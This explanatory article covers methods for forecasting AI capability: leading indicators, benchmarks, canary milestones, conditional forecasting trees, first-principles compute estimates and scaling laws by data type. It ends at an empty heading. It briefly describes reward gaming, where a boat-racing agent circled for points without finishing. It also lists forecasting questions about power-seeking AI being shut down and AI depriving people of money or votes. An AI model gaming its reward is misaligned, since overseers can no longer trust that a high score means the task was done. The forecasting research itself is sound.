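# Forecasting AI capability from data type, task type and environment complexity

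## What a marker of AI progress is

Forecasting AI capability means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, model the growth of computing power and extend past trends. Governments, companies and safety researchers use the forecasts to decide what to prepare for. Much of the work involves looking for things people can observe today that help predict what later systems will do, such as the kind of data a model learns from or the kind of task it has just mastered.

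The thing to predict is capability, which the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a standardised test that gives every system the same set of tasks and scores each one. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test was new. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, close to the 90% or so that human experts manage. After that, so many models scored in the high 80s that the test hardly distinguished them. A score is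 evidence of capability, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful a system will be in the real world.

A marker is an observable feature of AI systems, their training or their tasks that a forecaster uses to predict later capability. A marker is a leading indicator if it changes before the capability does and a lagging indicator if it changes afterwards. The lead time is the interval between the marker's change and the change it predicts. These terms come from economics. The OECD, for example, publishes monthly indices meant to turn up or down before the economy does. It aims for a lead time of six to nine months, though the actual lead time varies. It treats the indices as qualitative, so it takes a downturn in an index as a warning of a downturn in the business cycle but not as a measure of its size.

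Forecasters also watch inputs, meaning the computing power (compute), money and people that go into AI development. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda based on the opinions of invited experts, lists compute, talent and investment alongside benchmark performance as possible indicators. It helps to separate inputs from markers, because inputs measure the resources developers use, while markers describe what those resources go into and what comes out. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in compute as one of the more robust signals, but they call compute necessary but not sufficient for capability. Two developers with equal budgets can end up with very different systems if one trains on web text alone and the other adds a million programming exercises.

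### How models learn

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in stages. In pretraining, the model is given the beginning of a text and predicts what comes next, and training adjusts the model after each error. It repeats this on billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training.

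Reinforcement learning is one of the methods they use there, though it is much older than language models. A system observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward that depends on how good the result was. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the action in each situation that brings the largest total reward over time. The system can learn without being told the right action, but someone has to supply the reward. For language models, one source has been human raters who compare answers.

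Another source is an automatic check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. This is a verifiable reward. Unlike with human ratings, a developer can let the model make as many attempts as the computing budget allows without paying anyone to judge them. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, but those between January 2025 and early 2026 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that developers now apply reinforcement learning to all major general-purpose models to improve their reasoning.

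### An early list of conditions

Five years before that, reinforcement learning was mostly applied to board games, video games and robots. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) listed four conditions under which it then worked best: a well-defined environment, a clear reward, plenty of data and a lot of computing power. ("Deep" means that the policy is a neural network with many layers.) Real problems rarely met all four, and they thought this was why so few such systems were in use. They proposed that people concerned with the effects of AI should follow research on these obstacles. The first three conditions correspond to the three families of marker that forecasters still use, and the fourth, computing power, is an input.

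An environment is whatever a system observes and acts on. To count as well defined, it had to let designers feed observations to the system, list the possible actions and treat time as a series of separate steps. Go meets this description exactly. Whittlestone and colleagues noted that environments outside the laboratory are noisy, that trials there are slow and expensive, and that a wrong action can hurt someone. These environments also change, and a robot arm that has learned to pick up one kind of object at one place on a factory line would most likely fail if the object or the place changed. So the researchers suggested watching for better generalisation to new situations and better transfer of skills from simulation to the physical world, which are both markers that track environment complexity.

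The condition about reward concerns the task. A reward had to suit the task, carry enough information to learn from, and resist gaming. In one well-known failure, designers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, assuming that a high score meant winning. The system learned to score points by driving in circles and knocking over targets, without ever finishing the race. Many real tasks have no easily defined objective. In others, a system may take thousands of actions before it receives any reward, and it may be impossible to work out which actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Task type therefore depends partly on whether anyone can check the result, and a long delay before the reward is one of the things that make a task difficult.

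A reinforcement learner produces its own data by trying things, so "plenty" of data required an environment in which attempts were quick and used few resources. The corresponding obstacle was data efficiency, the ability to learn from far fewer attempts. Whittlestone and colleagues expected progress on it to extend reinforcement learning to settings where data is scarce or expensive. The family of markers called data type covers what a model learns from and how easily its developers can get more of it.

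Their purpose was governance, and they gave no dates. They expected that better simulation and data efficiency would make self-driving cars more feasible, and that after a breakthrough in generalisation, systems might soon handle a range of everyday tasks. They also wanted to detect uneven progress. If companies began to deploy such systems widely while research on reliability made no progress, that would be one of the "warning signs" that deployment had moved ahead of safety.

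Whittlestone and colleagues' list of conditions has held up better than their list of likely domains. They named recommender systems, city infrastructure and manufacturing as likely domains for the near future. Reinforcement learning instead made some of its most striking gains in mathematics and programming, after pretraining had given models broad knowledge to start from. Both fields fit the conditions well, because a program can check the result and attempts are easy to repeat. But a forecaster using the conditions in 2021 would still have needed to recognize that language models were about to meet them.

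### From marker to forecast

Every forecast made from a marker passes through the same four steps, whether or not the forecaster spells them out.

1. Observe the marker, and record how it has changed up to now.
2. Assume a link between the marker and the capability of interest.
3. Project the marker forward.
4. Use the link to convert the projection into a claim with a date, such as "systems will do X by year Y".

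Computer chess supplies the neatest case. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. It passed the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and that was the year in which IBM's Deep Blue beat him. The ratings were Elo ratings, which players gain and lose through the results of their games. On the usual scale, a player with rating *R* who meets an opponent with rating *S* has an expected score of

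1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64. The second step of the chain was therefore almost free, because a chess rating already is a statement about who will beat whom. Nearly all the risk lay in the third step, in the bet that the line would stay straight.

Language models are rarely so easy to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models would do as agents, that is, when they act on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from an input or a release date. Others first estimated an intermediate measure of general ability. After testing the methods on past data from 38 models, the researchers chose one that uses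 a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on human judgements of competing models, and then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether agents can fix real software problems, they forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would have a success rate of 87%, and ordinary agents, built with little effort to improve their performance, would have a rate of 54%.

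Here the third step takes no work, since dates advance by themselves. The uncertainty is instead in the links, which come from fitting curves to earlier models and hold only as long as capability keeps coming from the same sources. Pimpale and colleagues noted that their method did not account for the recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so the forecast might be too low.

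### Early as well as correlated

Forecasters can judge a marker the way economists judge indicators of currency crises, by comparing its signals with what happened afterwards. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart) proposed watching a number of economic indicators and treating any reading beyond a set threshold as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a paper for the United States Federal Reserve, sorts each month's reading for an indicator into four categories, according to whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed.

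The same scoring works for AI. In an invented example, a forecaster has records for forty quarters. The best score on some benchmark jumped in quarters 8, 16, 32 and 40, with no other jumps during the records or in the year after them. The marker is the share of new training tasks whose results a program can check. Any quarter in which that share rises by more than five percentage points counts as a signal, and a signal is good if a jump follows within the next four quarters. Signals came in quarters 5 to 7, 13 to 15, 20 to 22, and 30 and 31.

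| | Jump within the next four quarters | No jump within the next four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 quarters (good signals) | 3 quarters (false alarms) |
| No signal | 8 quarters (missed signals) | 21 quarters (correct silence) |

The signals in quarters 20 to 22 were a false alarm, because the next jump was ten quarters away. The jump in quarter 40 was a missed event, because there was no signal in the year before it. The first signals came nine, nine and six months before the other three jumps. Without the marker, a forecaster would put the chance of a jump within a year at 16 in 40, or 40%. After a signal, the chance was 8 in 11, or 73%. Edison also uses a noise-to-signal ratio, which divides the rate of false alarms in quiet periods by the rate of good signals in the period before an event. Here that is 3/24 divided by 8/16, or 0.25. A marker with a ratio of 1 would be worthless,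 since its signals would be equally common in both periods.

Suppose a second marker, the number of programmers who hand whole tasks over to AI, surges only in the quarter of every jump and the quarter after. It is a lagging indicator and useless as a warning. None of its seven signals falls in the year before a jump, so its rate of good signals is zero and its noise-to-signal ratio is infinite. Yet it correlates with the jumps much better than the first marker does, so it would look like the better of the two on a ten-year chart.

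The forecaster might lower the threshold to catch the jump that the first marker missed. If a rise of three points counts as a signal, the marker gains two good signals, in quarters 38 and 39, and nine more false alarms. All four jumps now have a warning, but the noise-to-signal ratio rises to 0.8, and the chance of a jump after a signal falls to 10 in 22, or 45%, barely above the base rate of 40%.

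Real indicators pose the same dilemma. In Edison's data, the inflation-adjusted exchange rate's deviation from its trend had the best noise-to-signal ratio of any indicator. But it ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises preceded by at least one signal, because it gave long runs of good signals before some crises and none before many others. That comparison used up to 91 crises in 28 countries. AI has a single history with a handful of jumps, and in the invented example one more lucky signal before quarter 40 would have raised the record from three out of four to four out of four.

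## How markers are chosen

AI's short history contains too few jumps in capability for forecasters to judge many markers by their record, so they choose most markers on other grounds. One way is to list the properties a good marker needs and discard the candidates that lack them. Researchers have also asked experts which advances would make others possible, and measured how much the answer to a question would change a forecast. A more speculative method starts from the data, feedback and computing power a task requires, regardless of what AI can do now.

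### Criteria for a task attribute

Forecasting would be easy if every task came with a difficulty rating on the same scale as the models' own ratings, as in chess. A forecaster would extend the line of the best models' ratings and see when it passed the rating of the task. But a task earns such a rating only through the successes and failures of the models that attempt it. If every model fails, all anyone knows is that the task is too hard. The forecaster needs a stand-in for difficulty, some attribute of the task that people can observe before AI can do it. Four properties make an attribute useful for this:

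- It is measurable, so people can find or estimate its value in advance.
- It is interpretable, so someone can roughly place a new task without collecting data on it.
- Its trend is stable, meaning that the level AI can handle has moved at a fairly steady rate.
- It is sufficient, meaning that it explains nearly all of what makes a task hard for AI.

Human working time is one candidate. People can time a task or estimate how long it would take, most of them have a feel for what a two-hour job is, and the length of task that models can complete has grown fairly steadily. Sufficiency is a harder test. In symbols, it requires that

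true difficulty = *f*(attribute) + error,

where *f* is a fixed rule that turns the attribute's value into a difficulty, and the error is whatever the rule misses. The error has to be small, and nothing else about the task should predict it. If something does, the attribute has left out part of what makes tasks hard.

Consider, as a hypothetical example, two tasks that would each take a skilled person two hours. One is clean, with a clear goal and all the information supplied, and the other is messy. If working time alone predicted success, a model would succeed equally often at both. But if the clean task had a difficulty rating of 1,400 and the messy one 1,600, the Elo formula predicts that a model rated 1,500 would succeed at the clean task 64% of the time and the messy one 36% of the time. A benchmark of only clean tasks would then put the model's success rate on two-hour work at 64%,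 although its rate on an even mix of the two would be 50%.

The price of a job failed this test. It is easy to look up and understand, but it turned out to have little to do with how hard the job was for AI, even though one might expect clients to pay more for harder work. The jobs came from OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of over 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. The programming jobs range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In other jobs, the model has to pick the best technical proposal, as a manager would.

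An early result suggests that a job's price is a weak guide to its difficulty. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the managerial ones, and would have earned about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the money. If the expensive jobs had been much harder, its share of the money should have been well below its share of the jobs. Price presumably depends on how much clients need the result as well as on how difficult the work is. A forecast that AI will soon manage $5,000 jobs would therefore be of very little help in identifying those jobs.

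A researcher can test whether an attribute is sufficient by checking whether other features of the tasks help explain how hard they are for AI. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an exercise of this kind. The author had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade benchmark tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on various factors, and then looked at how those factors correlated with the tasks' difficulty for AI. The results left the author somewhat more convinced that simple, objectively measurable properties are poor descriptions of where AI is unusually strong. This suggests that a single sufficient attribute may be hard to find, and some forecasters prefer to track several at once.

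The criteria are more useful for ruling out candidates than for finding them. The results also depend on the tasks, since an attribute may look sufficient on tidy benchmark tasks but fail on ordinary work. Apparent stability may likewise depend on the choice of benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* notes that selection effects probably influence which benchmarks people build, and that most benchmarks are far from independent. The same trend on 20 benchmarks might amount to something like three independent data points.

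### Canaries on a causal map

In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone call an early warning sign of dramatic AI progress a canary, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They were dissatisfied with surveys in which experts guess the date of human-level AI, because these give no reasons for the dates and few hints about what to watch in the meantime. To find candidate canaries, they asked experts what was holding AI back. Their method is to collect milestones, map how the milestones depend on one another, and pick out those that many others depend on.

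For the first step, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts. Nine worked on machine learning and five were computer scientists who specialised in AI. The others came from psychology, animal cognition, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The interviews concerned high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They asked about the limits of deep learning, including what it would never be able to do and which limitations other people seemed not to notice. They did not ask for milestones directly, because nobody is trained to list the steps to human-level AI.

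They then turned each limitation into a milestone. If an expert said that deep learning could not reason about causes, "causal reasoning" became a milestone. The list has more than thirty entries, including common sense, mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension and conscious perception. Because they kept each expert's wording, some entries may be the same ability under different names.

In the second step, the milestones become points on a map with arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. For instance, one arrow leads from forming abstract concepts to accounting for things that nobody can observe directly, and another leads from there to causal reasoning. The researchers used a fuzzy cognitive map, which can also show the strength of each link as a weight, but they left the weights out. They recommended that groups of experts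 from different fields draw such maps in a workshop, merge them, and vote on any remaining disagreements, but for this first trial the researchers drew the map themselves.

The third step is to count arrows. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries, and the 2020 map produced two. One was the ability to form symbol-like representations, which break an input down into separate, reusable parts. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can later retrieve and revise. Flexible memory had arrows to five other milestones:

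- reinterpreting old data in the light of new information, which means retrieving and altering what is stored;
- learning from data that keeps changing;
- learning continually, without a separate training period;
- coping with environments in which rewards come long after the actions that earned them, because a system has to remember what it did;
- reasoning by analogy, which compares a new case with earlier ones.

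*Artificial Canaries* (2021), a revised account of the method, also allowed a bottleneck to count as a canary, even one with a single outgoing arrow, as long as it blocks the way to something very important. The new map added a third candidate, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows that determine which milestones are canaries. They called their map far from definitive and cited an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. A milestone's arrow count also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. For example, if learning continually and learning from changing data are one ability, flexible memory loses an arrow. New research can also add arrows, which can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary.

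Even with a perfect map, a forecaster would need to know when a system had reached a canary, and "flexible memory" has no obvious scale. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that researchers build benchmarks for the canary abilities. The map's arrows also don't show how long one milestone takes to follow another. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that once AI acquires a canary ability, the milestones that depend on it might follow very quickly, leaving little time to prepare. They preferred a low threshold for calling something a canary because they thought putting slightly too much effort into monitoring false alarms was better than missing a major change. That policy is reasonable for a government with enough staff, but it does not tell a forecaster how far to revise a prediction when AI reaches a canary milestone.

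### How far an answer would move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to measure how much a person expects to learn about a distant outcome from the answer to a question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the question's value of information and applies the measure to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a chain of earlier events, each with an estimate of how much more or less likely it would make that outcome.

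1. In an interview of about an hour, the participant first estimates the probability of the final outcome.
2. The participant names events that might happen by some earlier date, have at least a 10% chance, and would change that estimate a great deal. After choosing the best one, the participant gives a new estimate on the assumption that it happens. The interviewer usually repeats this for two later dates.
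3. Question writers turn the events into questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.
4. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how likely the final outcome would be if it happened. The researchers calculate the value of information from these numbers.

The calculation is short. In an invented example, a forecaster gives some outcome *U* a probability of 0.30. A marker *c* has a probability of 0.40, and if it appears, the probability of *U* rises to 0.50. The two cases have to average out to the original forecast, so

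0.30 = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × P(*U* | no *c*),

which gives P(*U* | no *c*) = 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. The forecaster thus has a 40% chance of moving up by 0.20 and a 60% chance of moving down by about 0.13. On average these changes cancel exactly, as they must for anyone whose beliefs are consistent, so a measure of information has to ignore their direction. The simplest way is to square them:

0.40 × 0.20² + 0.60 × 0.133² ≈ 0.027.

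Learning the outcome itself would give the largest possible expected squared change, 0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.21. The marker gives about 13% of that.

McCaslin and colleagues used a different measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is standard in statistics. For a forecast that moves from *p* to *q*, it is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

They averaged this over the two possible answers and divided by the forecaster's initial uncertainty, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The result is the share of that uncertainty the answer would remove on average. With logarithms to base 2, the invented marker would remove an average of about 0.091 of the initial 0.881 bits, or 10%.

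Both measures give higher scores to markers that could plausibly happen or not. Suppose another event would raise the forecast to 0.90 but has only a 1% chance of happening. It removes just 1.3% of the uncertainty, because it almost certainly won't happen, and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from its absence. The interviewers found that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events of this kind.

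Between May 2022 and October 2023 the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction from AI very unlikely, then rated a selection of these questions and, for comparison, ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than every popular question. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

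The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. Most of the 13 questions had passed a filter that relied partly on one-minute ratings by the same eight people, whereas the researchers chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. But the filter was poor, since it had rejected the question that later scored highest, which concerned large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them. The researchers added that question back for a second survey, where it removed 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. By contrast, a popular question about language models and chess scored 0.00%. Chess may still be useful in a forecast of capability, because the questions here were scored against extinction, and the same question could score very differently against another outcome.

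A more basic difficulty is that the scores describe what people believe, and people believe different things. A separate group of experts, most of whom were much more worried about AI, rated some of the same questions. These are the average shares of uncertainty that the answers would remove for each group:

| Question | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned human-level AI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
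| High AI investment with low safety indicators | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |

"Aligned" means roughly that a system does what people intend. The question in the top row was about forty times as informative for the experts as for the superforecasters. Only four to six experts answered each question, so a single strong opinion could dominate an average, and the exact figures deserve little weight. But the institute found a similar split in another project. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI would learn most from questions about alignment, while sceptics would learn most from demonstrations of harmful abilities and the development of lethal technologies.

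The groups did agree on the top question for 2030, which was whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from such things as their money, the vote or the internet. Such agreement is valuable because the marker could change both groups' views, but more markers like it may be hard to find. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and a question framed in one person's terms may miss what matters to the other.

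The measure also doesn't account for lead time. The experts' questions for 2050 and 2070 reduced their uncertainty by 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions. A forecaster who chose markers by score alone would tend to pick events close to the outcome, which leave the least time to prepare. A fairer comparison would set a minimum lead time and rank only the markers that meet it.

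### Starting from what a task demands

Expert opinion and conditional forecasts both start from someone's picture of the future, which is usually based largely on current AI. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that this habit has repeatedly misled people. He contrasts extrapolating from present abilities with reasoning from first principles, by which he means estimating how hard a task is from factors such as the training data available for it, the cost of obtaining reward signals, and the abilities and resources of the human brain.

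Erdil's examples of failure come mostly from economics. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer had to be able to write down rules for every situation. Deep learning removed that requirement within a few years. Economists then began to describe AI as a prediction machine, which suited the systems of the mid-2010s but was too narrow for generative AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. Erdil notes that it mentioned none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions.

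Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, about 20% of tasks (weighted by wages) are exposed to language models, and automation would pay off in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. A productivity gain of about 18% on these tasks raises output by about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. He objects to keeping the 20% fixed, because he expects AI to learn many tasks that it cannot yet do at all.

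For such tasks, he proposes to start from the fact that the brain can do them. If a brain can perform a task, the following should be enough for a neural network to do so too:

- about 10¹⁵ calculations a second while it runs, a common estimate for the brain;
- about 10²⁴ calculations for training, since a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30;
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning;
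- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, the limit set by the size of the genome, which a search like evolution could find with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ calculations.

Erdil judged that developers could already get enough computing power and data for most tasks but still lacked the algorithm. They had passed 10²⁴ calculations in training only about two years earlier.

To estimate when the algorithm would be found, he assumed that developers had already used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ calculations in total, and that the search was equally likely to end in any order of magnitude between that total and 10⁴⁵. He expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving up to a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considered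 that too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The 10% figure depends heavily on the upper limit, which is based on the physics of how much useful computation evolution could have done. If the true limit were 10³⁵ and developers had already used 10³⁰, the same thousandfold growth would cover three of the five remaining orders of magnitude, and the chance would be 60% before any discount. The calculation is more useful as an argument against ruling out rapid progress than as a source of dates.

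Erdil's reasoning about the order in which AI learns tasks does not depend on that limit. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has the greatest advantage in data and where humans have the smallest advantage in learning algorithms. Evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than scientific reasoning, so he expects scientific work to be relatively exposed to automation. An influential 2023 study of language models and jobs had instead treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation. Following Erdil's reasoning, someone choosing markers would watch how much data exists for a task and how easily a developer can check the results, even while models still fail at it.

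### The case for trends

Gruetzemacher and colleagues viewed extrapolation more favourably. The experts they consulted rated forecasting methods from 1 to 5. Extrapolation averaged 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, compared with 3.64 and 3.88 across all methods. Theoretical models, the nearest thing on the list to Erdil's approach, scored almost as high for importance (3.98) but much lower for feasibility (3.3). Only six people rated each of these two methods, so the scores show little more than what a few specialists thought in 2020.

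The historical argument is stronger. Extending a trend line worked for the chess forecast, and Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was a good guide for nearly 50 years. The research agenda also cites evidence that extrapolation works for technology in general, though it adds that nobody had shown the same for AI. According to the agenda, the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and measures something decision makers care about. For example, a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as computing power grows, but researchers did not know which tasks a model with a given error could do. Scores on the tasks themselves mean more to decision makers, but they often rise unevenly.

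The chess forecast was based on decades of ratings, but most of the failed forecasts Erdil cites did not extrapolate from measured trends. Frey and Osborne, for instance, assumed that the tasks of the future would resemble those that computers could already handle. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks at which AI has reached some minimal competence, and claims an advantage for first principles only where AI does very badly or fails altogether. His evidence that first principles succeed there is also thin. His most famous example is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction, based on the brain's computing power and Moore's law, that human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

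The experts in the 2020 study rated hybrid methods, which combine statistics with judgement, as most important, with a score of 4.52. A forecaster can combine the two by using Erdil's distinction between tasks that AI still fails completely and tasks that the best models sometimes complete. While AI still fails completely, the available data and the effort needed to check results give some indication of whether it will master the task early or late. Once the best models sometimes succeed, the forecaster can extend the trend in their performance and start to estimate dates.

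## Data type: what models learn from

The data available for a task gives a rough idea of how early AI will master it, but what counts as data has changed several times. Early image classifiers learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. Language models learned from the web, and the newer ones also learn from the results of their own attempts. The main kind of data that a generation of models learns from is its data regime. Each regime has its own costs and limits:

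| Data regime | One training example | Main cost | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled datasets | A photograph with the label "cat" | Wages for labellers | Hours of human work |
| Web text | A passage, in which each next word is the right answer | Collecting and filtering pages | How much people have written and published |
| Human ratings | Two answers to a question, and a person's choice between them | Wages for raters | Raters' time and judgement |
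| Automatically checked attempts | A mathematics problem, the model's attempt, and a pass or fail | Computing power for the attempts | Problems that have a reliable check and suitable difficulty |
| Synthetic data | A worked solution from another model | Computing power to generate and filter text | What the other model knows or can check |
| Experience in environments | A series of actions in a copy of an office program, with their results | Specialists who build the environment, and computing power | Builders' time or, in the real world, the pace of events |

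Developers have mostly added the newer regimes to the older ones. They still train current chatbots on web text first, then on several of the other kinds of data.

Every label took some human work. Low-skilled workers often did it for a few dollars an hour, according to Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025). Web text needs no labellers, because the next word of any passage serves as the label. Developers count this text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. An English token is about 0.8 words.

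When answers can be checked automatically, a small amount of human-made material can yield much more training data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's developers started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens in its attempts to solve them.

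With synthetic data, by contrast, the model learns to predict the generated text itself, as it would a web page. This can save a lot of training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But someone first had to train the larger model, and the text it generates is unlikely to show skills it lacks.

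### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), both prominent reinforcement learning researchers, predict that experience will eventually dwarf human data. In their account, AI systems in the era of simulation mastered Go and video games but could not handle open-ended problems. In the era of human data, models gained breadth, but they lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to combine breadth with that ability.

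They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Human data also cannot contain a theorem that nobody has found. Human ratings have a similar limit, because a model gets no reward for a good idea that the rater fails to appreciate. Any fixed method of generating synthetic data would soon produce data that is too easy for an improving model. Experience avoids this problem because a system attempts harder tasks as it improves, and so produces better data.

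Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this to everyday life. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and activity for months and be rewarded based on measurements such as resting heart rate. This is the weakest part of their case, because the assistant would wait months for a noisy result and could not try a million plans on the same person. AlphaProof could make millions of attempts and get an exact result from a proof checker each time. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine the health measurements into a reward and adjust it to the user's feedback, but they report no experiment that tests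 the idea. AlphaProof supports the narrower claim that experience can outgrow human data where checking is quick and reliable.

### How fast the error falls

Data type could help predict capability because it affects what a model can learn. Besiroglu and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games of Go, with GPT-3, which learned from text. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. The two systems also differed in design, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a model could not learn French from any number of Go games.

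Data type may also affect how quickly a model improves. Researchers measure this with the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained the same kind of network on images, video, mathematics problems, and pairs of images and captions, and compared the results with earlier ones for text. The loss followed a power law:

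*L*(*x*) = *L*∞ + (*x*₀/*x*)^*α*.

Here *x* is compute, dataset size or model size, and *x*₀ is a constant. *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large *x* becomes, because the data is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss. The exponent *α*, which differed between kinds of data, determines how fast this loss falls as *x* grows.

Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−*α*), and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*α*) times the compute. Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The last column assumes growth of 4.5 times a year:

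| Data | Exponent for compute | Fall in reducible loss with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% | 59 times | 2.7 |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 141 times | 3.3 |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 1,024 times | 4.6 |
| Text | 0.048 | 10% | 1.9 million times | 9.6 |

This comparison makes text look worse to learn from than it should. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss of text, so the text exponent describes the fall in the total loss. Suppose a model's loss on text is 3.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.048 reduces the total to 2.69. The reducible part falls from 1.3 to 0.99, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.12. That would put text between video and the larger images, and halving the reducible loss would take under four years.

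The exponent also depends on how researchers present the data. For the same photographs, it was 0.19 at 8 × 8 pixels, 0.16 at 16 × 16 and 0.10 at 32 × 32. A forecaster therefore cannot apply a single exponent for images to a new system.

### Does data set the slope?

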